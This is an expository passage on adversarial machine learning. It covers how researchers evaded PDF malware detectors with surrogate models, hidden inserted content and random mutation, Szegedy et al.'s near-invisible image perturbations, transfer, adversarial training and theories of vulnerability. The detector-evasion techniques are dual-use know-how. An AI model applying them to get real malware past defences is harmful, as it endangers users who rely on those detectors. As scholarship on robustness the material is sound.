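Few attackers have a copy of the model they want to fool. Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows which keywords the detector counts and what type of model it is, but doesn't have the trained model or its training files. This attacker collects 100 PDFs, submits them to the detector, and uses its answers to train a copy, called a surrogate model. The attacker can compute the surrogate's gradient, so they run the attack on it and send the result to the real detector. If an adversarial example made for one model also fools another, researchers say it transfers.

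Without mimicry, the attack succeeded almost as often with limited knowledge as with full knowledge. Maiorca and colleagues report that adding 30 to 40 keywords was enough to evade most of the models. Biggio and Roli regard the 2013 experiment as the first to show transfer, though only between models of the same type trained on different data. Others later extended surrogate attacks to deep networks.

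A hundred queries is far fewer than the thousands that Lowd and Meek's spammers needed to find good words. The results were similar without any queries, when the attacker used the files' true labels instead of the detector's, because the detector classified almost all of the files correctly.

The comparison favors this attack, though, because the attacker knew the roughly 100 features from the start, while Lowd and Meek's attacker had to discover which of thousands of words mattered. The surrogate's files also came from the test half of the same 1,000-file collection, and a real attacker's files would probably resemble the detector's training data less closely.

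### From keyword counts to working files

Biggio and colleagues altered lists of keyword counts but never built PDF files with those counts, which is a larger gap in the experiment. They considered building the files straightforward, because an attacker could add comments to raise the count of /Comment, or pages to raise the count of /PageLayout.

Maiorca and colleagues, including Biggio, are more cautious. They call the missing step the inverse feature-mapping problem, which is to find a file that has the feature values the attack requires and still does what the malware is supposed to do. Even adding content can cause problems, since a keyword for fonts or pages in the wrong object may change how the file displays or break the exploit.

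*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) points out that the distance between two lists of features, as measured by a norm, does not show whether the altered PDF has correct syntax. A file with fifty changed keywords might still work when one with three changed keywords is broken.

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov tested the attack on real files and on PDFrate, a public online detector that rated any PDF from 0 to 100 percent malicious. PDFrate used 202 features, and its makers had documented 135 of them. Šrndić and Laskov could set 35 of them freely and increase another 33.

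They put the extra content between the file's index and the section at its end. A PDF reader starts at the end and jumps to the index, skipping the added content, so the malware worked as before. A separate analysis service confirmed that every altered file was still malicious. PDFrate, however, read the file from beginning to end and counted everything, including the added content.

The features were much less independent than the attack assumes. For one file, the gradient search produced a target with 918 end-of-object markers, no JavaScript and a size of −426,760 bytes. Šrndić and Laskov made each change separately and hoped the result would be close enough. The file they built had 465 markers, 3 JavaScript keywords and a size of 26,782 bytes.

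PDFrate's model was a random forest, a collection of 1,000 decision trees that vote, so it had no gradient. Šrndić and Laskov therefore ran the gradient attack with mimicry on a surrogate SVM. They used 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training data, all but three of which started with a maliciousness score of 100 percent. The median score fell to about 34 percent with a surrogate trained on files they collected themselves, and to 29 percent with one trained on PDFrate's data. In both cases, at least three quarters of the files ended up below 50 percent.

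The 34 percent is surprising because the attack relied on a poor surrogate, which classified only 61 percent of PDFrate's training files correctly. But the gradient accounts for only part of the result. Šrndić and Laskov also tried simply copying the features of harmless files. They made 30 versions of each malicious file and submitted the one that did best against a local model. The median score fell to between 28 and 42 percent, depending on what the attacker knew.

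Šrndić and Laskov chose PDFrate partly because its makers had published many of its features and did not retrain it regularly. They acknowledge that the content they inserted is trivial to detect for anyone who knows where to look. Maiorca and colleagues add that a detector that reads files the way Adobe Reader does would ignore this content.

### Errors in both directions

Feature-level tests can exaggerate the danger of an attack. PDFrate's designers had tried one that gives the most important features random values typical of harmless files. Šrndić and Laskov found that it severely reduced the detector's accuracy when they changed only the lists of features, but had little effect when they built the corresponding files. They could modify only five of the ten targeted features, and changing those also altered other features.

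Such tests can also make detectors look too safe, since they exclude changes a real attacker could make. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) dropped the assumption that attackers can only add content. Its program randomly deleted, inserted and replaced objects in a malicious PDF, then opened each variant in an isolated virtual machine to see whether it still contacted the same web addresses. It kept the working variants with the most promising scores and altered them again. The program needed the detector's score for each variant but not its gradient.

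It found working variants of all 500 malicious files, and these variants got past a reimplementation of PDFrate. It did the same against Hidost, Šrndić and Laskov's nonlinear detector from 2013. Their own strongest attack on Hidost had succeeded with only 0.025 percent of files. On one desktop computer, the search averaged 16 minutes per file against PDFrate and 5 minutes against Hidost.

Most of the 2,859 variants that evaded Hidost combined additions with deletions. Another 761 used additions alone, so some files evaded Hidost with only the kind of change its designers had considered.

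Inserting a single page from a harmless document was enough to get 155 of the 500 files past PDFrate. Xu and colleagues examined one file in which added pages had raised the number of fonts from 0 to 70, and found that this change lowered its score the most. Most malware in the training data contained no fonts because its creators had not bothered to include text, so the detector had learned to rely on a habit that they could easily change.

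The 500 files were not a random sample. Xu and colleagues started with 10,980 and discarded most of them because the malware did nothing observable in their virtual machine. Hidost detected only 502 of the remaining 1,384 before any attempt at evasion, so an attacker could have got most of them past it unmodified. Hidost's developers had reported a detection rate above 99 percent on their own data.

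The search also needs a steady supply of scores, and Xu and colleagues accept that hiding them might make it infeasible. An attacker could still develop variants against a different detector. Variants made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 files, although variants made to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only 2.

Attackers can also start with a harmless file and hide a malicious payload in it, changing as little else as possible. This attack, called reverse mimicry, requires no gradient either, and the starting file already has the features that a mimicry attack is meant to imitate. Maiorca and colleagues describe a test of three versions, with 500 files for each, in which no detector performed well against all three.

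The difference between altering features and altering files matters when training a detector on simulated attacks. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) compared both kinds of attack on Android malware detectors. Detectors retrained on feature-level attacks did not become highly robust to attacks that altered actual apps.

Malware detectors have continued to use keyword features since these results. The master's thesis *Evasion-Resistant PDF Malware Detection Using Statistical Byte-Level Features* (2026) describes Mimicus as a widely adopted detector that is still vulnerable to changes that leave a file working. Šrndić and Laskov originally wrote Mimicus to attack PDFrate.

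Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, argue that detectors need different features. Their model examines what each object in a PDF does and how the objects refer to one another, which are harder to disguise than a count. In their tests, it withstood the strongest attack that produces real files and had a false positive rate of 0.07 percent. Its accuracy was 99.93 percent on the main dataset but 96.62 percent on an extended one.

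## Szegedy et al. (2013): tiny changes that fool deep image classifiers

Three months after Biggio and colleagues presented their attack, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make a leading image classifier mistake photographs of quite different things for an ostrich by changing the photographs in ways a person would hardly notice. They wanted to know what deep networks learn, and their paper discusses no attacker or filter. A deep network passes an image through many layers of units, and each layer works on the outputs of the layer before.

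Part of the paper is about single units. Researchers often interpreted a unit by looking for what the images that activated it most strongly had in common, such as white flowers. Szegedy and colleagues tried the same with random mixtures of units and found equally clear themes, so they doubted that single units have any special meaning. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, written for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that people are very good at finding themes in random collections, which weakens both the old interpretations and the new result.

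The other part of the paper is about how a network's answer responds to small changes in the image. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy et al. looked for the smallest change that would alter the label and expected the background or the object's shape to change, which would have revealed what the network was relying on. The changes they found were almost invisible.

### The smallest change that works

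Take an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, and a label l that the network does not currently give it. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here f(x) is the label the network assigns to x, and ‖r‖₂ is the L2 norm of the perturbation. The last condition keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, so the result is still a valid image.

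This is hard to solve directly. The label stays the same everywhere except at a decision boundary, where it jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with a penalty and minimised

c‖r‖₂ + loss(x + r, l)

over all valid images. The loss is high when the network considers label l unlikely. A common choice is −ln P(l), which is 4.6 when the network gives l a probability of 1 percent and 0.1 when it gives l 90 percent. The constant c sets how heavily the size of the perturbation counts against the loss.

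Szegedy et al. minimised this sum with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current input. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes how L-BFGS also stores a history of recent positions and gradients. The more the gradient changed over those steps, the more sharply the surface curves, and the shorter the next step must be to avoid overshooting. A complete record of the curvature for an image of 150,528 values would be a table of more than 22 billion numbers. L-BFGS stores only the last few steps instead, which is why the L stands for "limited-memory".

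Tabacof and Valle (2015) repeated the attack in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, with a memory of 15 steps and at most 150 rounds of optimisation. They point out that this kind of optimisation is practical here because the attack adjusts only the pixels, while training a large network can mean adjusting hundreds of millions of weights.

### Choosing the constant

Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they searched for the minimum c at which the solution gets the label l. This must be a slip, because c multiplies the size of the perturbation, so a low c puts only a small penalty on large perturbations.

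A small example shows the effect. Suppose there are only two labels and the attacker controls a single number r, the size of the change. Label l leads the other label by a gap of 10r − 2, so it wins once r is above 0.2. Converting the gap to a probability in the usual way, the attacker minimises c·r + ln(1 + e^(2 − 10r)). The best r depends on c as follows:

| c | Best r | Gap | Does label l win? |
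|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 2.2 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 4.9 | 0.204 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.16 | −0.4 | No |
| 9 | 0 | −2.0 | No |

The largest c that still succeeds, just under 5, gives the smallest change that works. Searching for the minimum c would push it towards zero, where the size of the change hardly matters and the result is an image that the network confidently misclassifies. Biggio and colleagues wanted something close to that, but Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest change.

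Later versions of the attack multiply the loss by the constant instead, so the right value is the lowest one that works. Tabacof and Valle start with a tiny value and double it until the attack succeeds. They then repeatedly test the midpoint between the highest value known to fail and the lowest known to succeed.

Every value of the constant needs a new optimisation, so the attack is slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, measured more than 50 seconds for one small photograph on a laptop, compared with 1.1 seconds for their own method. The L-BFGS attack also only approximates the smallest perturbation, because its search, like gradient descent, can get stuck. On the four networks used to compare the two methods, its perturbations were 4 to 30 percent larger than DeepFool's. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found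 that −ln P(l) was a poor choice of loss, and that their preferred replacement made the perturbations on digit images about a fifth smaller. The sizes Szegedy and colleagues reported are therefore upper limits, and their networks were probably somewhat more fragile than the figures suggest.

### Photographs labelled "ostrich"

The main target was AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 competition on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs with 1,000 labels. Tabacof and Valle report that AlexNet's five best guesses did not include the correct label for 15.3 percent of the competition images, the best result that year.

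Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image they tried. They measured the size of a perturbation by squaring the change in each pixel value, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Over 64 photographs, the average perturbation for AlexNet was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 of the 255 grey levels in an ordinary image file. The paper shows examples next to the originals, with the difference magnified ten times. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph shown "ostrich, Struthio camelus".

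Szegedy et al. state that they chose these examples strictly at random and discarded none afterwards, so the result does not depend on picking photographs that were easy to attack. The abstract on the paper's web page calls the perturbation "imperceptible", but the final version of the paper calls it "hardly perceptible". The average of 0.0065 also does not show how many photographs an attacker could get past the network with a change of, say, one grey level. A security evaluation curve would show this.

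Saving an adversarial image to a file could undo the attack. The attack treats brightness as continuous, but a saved image stores whole grey levels, so rounding moves each value by up to half a level. That is a noticeable fraction of 1.7, and an example that has only just crossed the boundary could cross back. Carlini and Wagner note that earlier work largely ignored this problem. They rounded all their adversarial images, and where rounding spoiled the attack, they could always repair it by adjusting one pixel at a time. Against a newer ImageNet network, they succeeded by changing only the last binary digit of each pixel value, so no value moved by more than one grey level.

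Tabacof and Valle found the same result with a different network, OverFeat, which came fourth in the 2013 competition. They attacked it using 25 photographs and five target labels for each. The perturbations had an average standard deviation of 1.9 grey levels, and the altered photographs were virtually indistinguishable from the originals.

Szegedy and colleagues also attacked a network trained on about ten million YouTube images, with a classifier on top that decided whether a picture showed a car. They altered pictures of cars until the classifier no longer labelled them as cars. This experiment most resembles an attack on a filter, since there were only two possible answers and the altered picture had to avoid detection.

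### Digits and random noise

Any classifier makes mistakes if the picture is bad enough, so Szegedy and colleagues compared their perturbations with random noise on the MNIST digits. Adversarial changes with an average size of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1, about sixteen times as large, made the digits hard for a person to read but left accuracy at 51 percent, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. Accuracy therefore depends far more on which pixels change, and in which direction, than on how much they change in total.

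In the digit experiments, shallow models had this weakness too. An average change of 0.062 was enough to fool a linear classifier, and 0.058 was enough for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Szegedy and colleagues trained another linear classifier with an extremely strong penalty on large weights, the remedy that Lowd and Meek had tried on spam filters. The necessary change rose to 0.14, but the classifier got 20 percent of ordinary test digits wrong, compared with 7.4 percent under a weak penalty.

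A change of 0.06 is about 15 grey levels, roughly nine times the change for AlexNet, and it is visible on a plain black background. Tabacof and Valle also found that digits needed larger and more visible changes than photographs. But a photograph of AlexNet's input size has 192 times as many values as a digit image, so tiny changes to each value can add up. The typical perturbation had a larger L2 norm for the photographs, at about 2.5, than for the digits, at about 1.7.

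### Transfer between networks

The paper's most surprising claim was that adversarial examples made for one network also fool others, even those trained on different data. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C had the same design, with two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had layers of 123 and 456 units. They then made adversarial versions of test digits for each network and ran them through the other two.

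| Images shown | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A, size 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B, size 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for C, size 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
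| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Examples made for A fooled C, which shared no training images with A, 5.9 percent of the time. C misread 2.4 percent of digits altered with noise of about the same size and 2.1 percent of unaltered digits, so the adversarial examples raised the error rate about 3.5 percentage points above that for noise. The sample may have been only 256 images, since the transfer rates in the first three rows all match whole numbers of images out of 256. If so, 5.9 percent is 15 digits.

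Enlarging the same perturbations to 0.1 raised C's errors to 43 percent, while noise of that size still had almost no effect. This is much stronger evidence that the networks share a weakness, but the changes were about 60 percent larger than those needed to fool A alone, and they were easier to see.

An earlier comparison in the paper, of networks trained on the same data, gave equally uneven results. Examples made for a network with 200 units per hidden layer fooled one with 100 units 20.3 percent of the time, but examples made for the smaller network fooled the larger one only 6.6 percent of the time. A classifier built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, misclassified less than 3 percent of the examples made for either network.

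Later summaries often leave out these proportions. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, wrote that classifiers with different designs or training data often misclassify the same adversarial example. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that perturbations computed for one network could also fool multiple networks. Both statements are true of some examples, but they might suggest to a reader that transfer usually works. Szegedy and colleagues were more careful, noting that the examples became considerably less effective on a network with different training data. Their transfer figures also cover only small networks and handwritten digits, not photographs, and count any wrong answer as a success, even if it wasn't the label the attack was aiming for.

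However, the experiment was a poor test of how well an attacker could make examples transfer by trying to. An attack that minimizes the change stops just across the first network's boundary, so the example fails if the second network's boundary is even slightly further out. The jump from 5.9 to 43 percent fits this explanation. So does the much higher success that Biggio and colleagues had with surrogate models, although they attacked a different kind of data. Their attack continued past the surrogate's boundary, which left a margin for differences between the surrogate and the real detector.

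### The first adversarial training

An obvious response to adversarial examples is to add them to the network's training data with the correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on digits with a network that had two hidden layers of 100 units. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the ordinary training images and continually replaced part of the pool with new examples made against the current version of the network. The test error fell below 1.2 percent. A network of this size reached 1.6 percent with only a penalty on large weights, and about 1.3 percent with carefully applied dropout, which switches off random units during training.

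Szegedy et al. got an improvement only when they made adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer, as well as for the input pixels, and used them to train the layers above. They kept a separate pool of examples for every layer and trained in alternation. Examples for the higher layers seemed considerably more useful than those for the input or the lower layers.

Goodfellow and colleagues got inconsistent results when they perturbed hidden layers during training. The 2013 network had units whose outputs could not exceed 1. In networks whose units have no upper limit, training made the hidden units' outputs so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered, so it was usually better to alter only the input image. They also explain that researchers could not experiment much with the original method because running L-BFGS throughout training took too much computation.

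These error rates are for ordinary digits. On the standard MNIST test set of 10,000 images, training on adversarial examples led to about 40 fewer errors than the weight penalty and about 10 fewer than dropout. The trial therefore indicates that such training can make a network slightly more accurate, but provides no evidence that it makes the network harder to fool. The Carnegie Mellon notes raise the same doubt about whether the training removes adversarial examples or just moves them elsewhere.

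Biggio and Roli compare the idea to an earlier spam filter, described by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, that adapted to simulated attacks. Biggio and colleagues had also suggested adding attack samples to the training set in their 2013 paper.

### Two papers, two questions

Biggio and colleagues presented their paper at a conference in Prague in late September 2013. Szegedy and colleagues posted theirs online on December 21, 2013, and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in Banff in April 2014. Biggio and Roli describe the two as parallel discoveries that started from different premises.

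Both methods follow the gradient of a trained model with respect to its input, and both keep the altered input valid. Biggio and colleagues listed L-BFGS, the method Szegedy and colleagues used, as one way to solve their problem, but chose plain gradient descent. The main difference is that Biggio and colleagues limited the size of the change and looked for the most confident mistake, while Szegedy and colleagues chose the wrong label in advance and looked for the smallest change that would produce it.

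Whether the changes were visible depended more on the pictures than on the methods. Biggio and colleagues allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels to their image of a 3. This is a root-mean-square change of about 6 grey levels if spread evenly over the image, and about 40 if concentrated in 20 pixels. Szegedy and colleagues needed 15 grey levels for digits, which is within this range, and only their photographs looked unaltered.

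An attacker often doesn't need an invisible change to evade a filter. Someone posting a forbidden photograph, for example, may not mind some visible speckling. According to Biggio and Roli, the main misconception about adversarial examples is that the perturbation should be as small as possible. A small change matters when a person also checks the image, or when the attacker wants to keep its full quality. Otherwise, a network that resists every invisible change may still be easy to evade.

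### Who was first

Many papers on deep networks date the study of adversarial examples from Szegedy and colleagues. Biggio and Roli consider this a mistake and date the field from 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues published their work on spam filters. Lowd and Meek followed soon afterwards. Biggio and Roli regard the altered spam messages as adversarial examples made against linear classifiers. They also mention an older case in which Matsumoto and colleagues fooled fingerprint readers with artificial fingers. By 2013 the subject also had its own workshops, including one at a leading machine-learning conference in 2007.

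Their complaint is partly about credit, but they also argue that deep-network researchers wasted effort rediscovering known techniques. Their examples include surrogate models and the repeated gradient steps with projection that Biggio and colleagues had used on PDF detectors.

There is good evidence that the two groups were not reading each other's work. The Carnegie Mellon notes from November 2014 describe the paper by Szegedy and colleagues as the first on adversarial examples. They include a suggestion to try a support vector machine to see what such examples would look like for other classifiers. Biggio and colleagues had published that experiment fourteen months earlier. The older work has since gained more recognition. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) credits Szegedy and colleagues with the surge of interest but accepts Biggio and Roli's point that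 the research began much earlier with spam.

The case for 2013 as a new beginning rests on what the later paper found. It is not very surprising that a few extra words can mislead a naive Bayes filter, and the recipient can see them. Deep networks seemed closer to perception. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports that researchers were coming to believe that distances between a network's internal features matched how similar two images look to a person. Szegedy and colleagues produced pairs of images that look the same to a person but that the network puts in unrelated categories. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that such classifiers had not learned the concepts behind the labels, however well they did on ordinary test images.

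Biggio and Roli are right that the idea of the attack was not new. By the end of 2013, other researchers had already used gradients to fool classifiers, used surrogate models, and treated evasion as an optimisation problem. The new findings were that the best image classifiers of the time had the same weakness, that it affected every photograph Szegedy et al. tried, and that the necessary change could be too small to notice. Their explanations were more tentative. They suggested that rare "pockets" of misclassified images lie near ordinary ones, and calculated upper bounds on how much each layer could amplify a change.

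*Intriguing properties of neural networks* was the runner-up for ICLR's first Test of Time award, given in 2024 for papers from its 2013 and 2014 conferences. ICLR (2024) credited the paper with helping to create the study of attacks on neural networks and defences against them. AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022) reports that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov received ICML's award for a 2012 paper on poisoning attacks. The evasion paper was published at ECML PKDD, which honoured a different paper from its 2013 conference, on measuring the area under precision-recall curves (ECML PKDD, 2023).

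## Theories of why adversarial examples exist

A network can label nearly every new photograph correctly and still mislabel others that look exactly like them. Szegedy and colleagues thought this seemed contradictory, and researchers have since proposed several explanations without agreeing on one. The explanations differ on whether an attacker can find a filter's weak points by studying another model, and on whether better training could remove them.

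### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images are extremely rare but lie close to almost every image, and compared them to the rational numbers. A number picked at random between 0 and 1 is almost certainly not a fraction, yet there are fractions as close as you like to any number. Similarly, a test set might never contain an adversarial image even if there is one near every picture in it. They called the regions where these images lie "pockets", which an optimiser can find even though random sampling around a picture would rarely hit one.

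The suggestion that adversarial images lie in pockets fits the observation that random noise does little harm, but it mostly restates what needs explaining. Szegedy and colleagues said they did not know how often such images occur. The suggestion also does not explain why two networks trained on different pictures should have pockets in the same places.

They also calculated how unstable a deep network could be. A layer's Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs:

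‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖

Here φ(x) is the layer's output for input x. If the layer's Lipschitz constant L is 10, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.1 can change the output by at most 1. The next layer can amplify that change, so the layers' constants multiply. The upper bounds on L for AlexNet's eight layers were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product is about 790,000, leaving aside the network's normalisation steps.

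A large bound does not prove that a network greatly amplifies small perturbations. The network reaches the bound only if every layer receives the perturbation in the direction that layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4. Together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

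A small Lipschitz bound would guarantee some resistance to perturbations. If a whole network had a constant of 1 and the output for its first choice of label led the second by 2, no perturbation with an L2 norm below about 1.4 could change the label, because the gap between two outputs can change by at most √2 times the total change in the outputs. With a constant of 790,000, the same lead guarantees resistance only to perturbations with a norm below about 0.000002. The perturbations that fooled AlexNet had a norm of about 2.5. Szegedy and colleagues proposed penalising large bounds during training, but they did not claim that the bounds explained why adversarial examples transfer.

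### Many small changes in the same direction

Researchers first attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that the networks were too linear.

Take a linear classifier with 150,528 inputs, as many as Falconsai's image filter has, and weights with an average size of 0.01. The attacker changes every input by 1/255, a single grey level, choosing the sign each time so that the score falls. The changes add up:

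150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If "nsfw" originally led "normal" by 2.2, it now trails by 3.7, and the score drops from 0.90 to 0.02. With random signs, most of the changes cancel out. If all the weights are the same size, they typically move the lead by about 0.015, which leaves the score at 0.90. Both perturbations have the same L2 and L-infinity norms, but the aligned one is 388 times as effective, which is the square root of the number of inputs. With only three inputs, it would be less than twice as effective, so everyday intuition about space doesn't help much here.

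A neural network isn't linear, but over a short distance its gradient does the job of the weights. The fast gradient sign method therefore attacks it in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

J is the loss for the correct label y, and ε is the L-infinity limit. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel changes by the full ε, as in the three-pixel example.

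The evidence for linearity is that such a crude attack works. With ε = 0.25, a large change of about 64 grey levels, a linear classifier misclassified 99.9 percent of altered handwritten digits. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear sums, misclassified 89.4 percent, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its mistakes. A similar network misclassified 87 percent of altered images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

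Goodfellow and colleagues also moved an image of one digit steadily along the attack direction and recorded the network's outputs. The network mislabeled the image over long, unbroken stretches of this path. An attacker who gets the direction roughly right and goes far enough will therefore succeed. This result doesn't fit the theory that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets, although it comes from only one digit.

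Experiments with less linear models gave mixed support to the theory that linearity causes adversarial examples. An RBF network, whose output falls off with distance from a central example, misclassified 55.4 percent of the attacked digits, but with only 1.2 percent confidence in its mistakes. However, such networks generalise poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper versions that both resisted attack and fitted their training data.

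The calculation with 150,528 inputs is less general than it looks, because it assumes the average weight stays at 0.01 however many inputs there are. If someone enlarges a picture by copying each pixel into a block of four, a classifier can give each copy a quarter of the original weight, and a change of one grey level everywhere then moves the score exactly as much as before. More inputs make a linear classifier fragile only if its weights also add up to more. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) also argue, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, that the curvature of the score must matter too, because attacks that recompute the gradient after every small step work better than the single step.

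### The geometry of many dimensions

Some researchers looked for an explanation that would apply to classifiers of any design. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used an artificial task in which a network had to tell which of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, a point in 500 dimensions lay on. After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 20 million others. An attack restricted to the inner sphere still found misclassified points, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

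Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier with a small but fixed share of errors on the inner sphere must have errors close to most points. In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever one puts the poles. The errors are furthest from everything else if they form a round cap at one pole. But even a cap with 1 percent of the surface has to stretch almost to the equator, where most of the other points are. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most roughly

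Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where μ is the error rate, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For an error rate of 1 percent in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. To double that distance, the classifier would have to make only about one error in 600,000.

The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors. A simpler network, whose form suited the task, learned a perfect solution from unlimited data and had no adversarial examples. When trained on only a million points, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside the range a perfect solution requires. These faults cancel out on a random point, but an attacker can look for a point where they don't. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that should give a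 nearly perfect and robust classifier for the two spheres from a modest sample.

Real images are not evenly spread over a sphere. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 percent of the images and lay at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7 percent had errors only 1.3 away. Geometry therefore allows much more robust digit classifiers than ordinary training produces.

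Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that covers even perfect classifiers. They treated an image as a point in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and considered a class whose label covers at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either already misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of another label, with a probability of at least

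1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, but the inequality behind it gives π. U is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube. If the class is spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and for ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.3 percent. In an image with 150,528 values, a change of size ε = 1 typically alters each value by less than one grey level.

The result depends heavily on U. If the images of a class are spread evenly over only half the range of each value, U is 2 to the power of 150,528, and the formula guarantees nothing unless the attacker can change each value by about 120 grey levels. Real photographs are probably more confined, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Shafahi and colleagues also note that the guarantee is weak for attacks with an L-infinity limit, the most common kind in experiments.

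Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the assumption behind such theorems on real images shrunk to several sizes. At higher resolutions, each class occupied an exponentially smaller part of the cube, which made the assumption less realistic, yet attacks became easier. Resolution seems to matter, but these theorems don't explain why. The cause could lie in the data or in the design of the networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

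Salvatore and colleagues estimated how many independent directions the images that a network assigns to a given class vary in. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network assigned, for instance, a 90 percent probability to "cat", and they repeated this many times. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network gave about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. If the images that a network classifies as cats extend in nearly every direction, a picture of a dog is likely to have such an image nearby. The number of dimensions was lower for networks that resisted attack better, down to about 250.

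The method may produce part of this result, because random noise already varies in every direction. If a small change makes the network confident, the samples will still fill nearly all the dimensions. The experiment shows that networks give confident labels to images that people would reject. Goodfellow and colleagues had found the same in 2014, when a maxout network labeled 98 percent of pure noise images as digits with more than 50 percent confidence. The experiment is weaker evidence that the number of dimensions causes the vulnerability.

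### Useful patterns that people ignore

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the perturbations contain real information. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person would notice it. They call a pattern a useful feature if it correlates with the correct label, and a robust feature if it remains correlated after the worst perturbation within the allowed limit.

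Suppose ear shape and a faint texture each have a value of +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. An attacker who can shift ear shape by at most 0.1 and the texture by up to 3 can make the texture indicate the wrong animal, but ear shape will still indicate the right one. Ordinary training doesn't favor ear shape, because both features are equally useful on ordinary pictures.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly until a standard network gave it a different label, then replaced the correct label with the new one. For example, a picture of a dog that the network now classified as a cat got the label "cat", although it still looked like a dog. They trained a fresh network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

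| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each class given one fixed wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10. A network that learned from what people can see would have called every dog a cat, so the network in the last row must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned helped it recognise unaltered dogs.

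The online journal *Distill* published replies the same year. Gabriel Goh found that some visible features had leaked into the version with random labels and could explain a small part of its accuracy. They can't explain the 43.7 percent accuracy on the other version, where visible features pointed to the wrong answer. Goh also noted that the formal definition allows artificial features, made by combining a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Ilyas and colleagues agreed but replied that a network trained on such combinations would not have worked on ordinary pictures.

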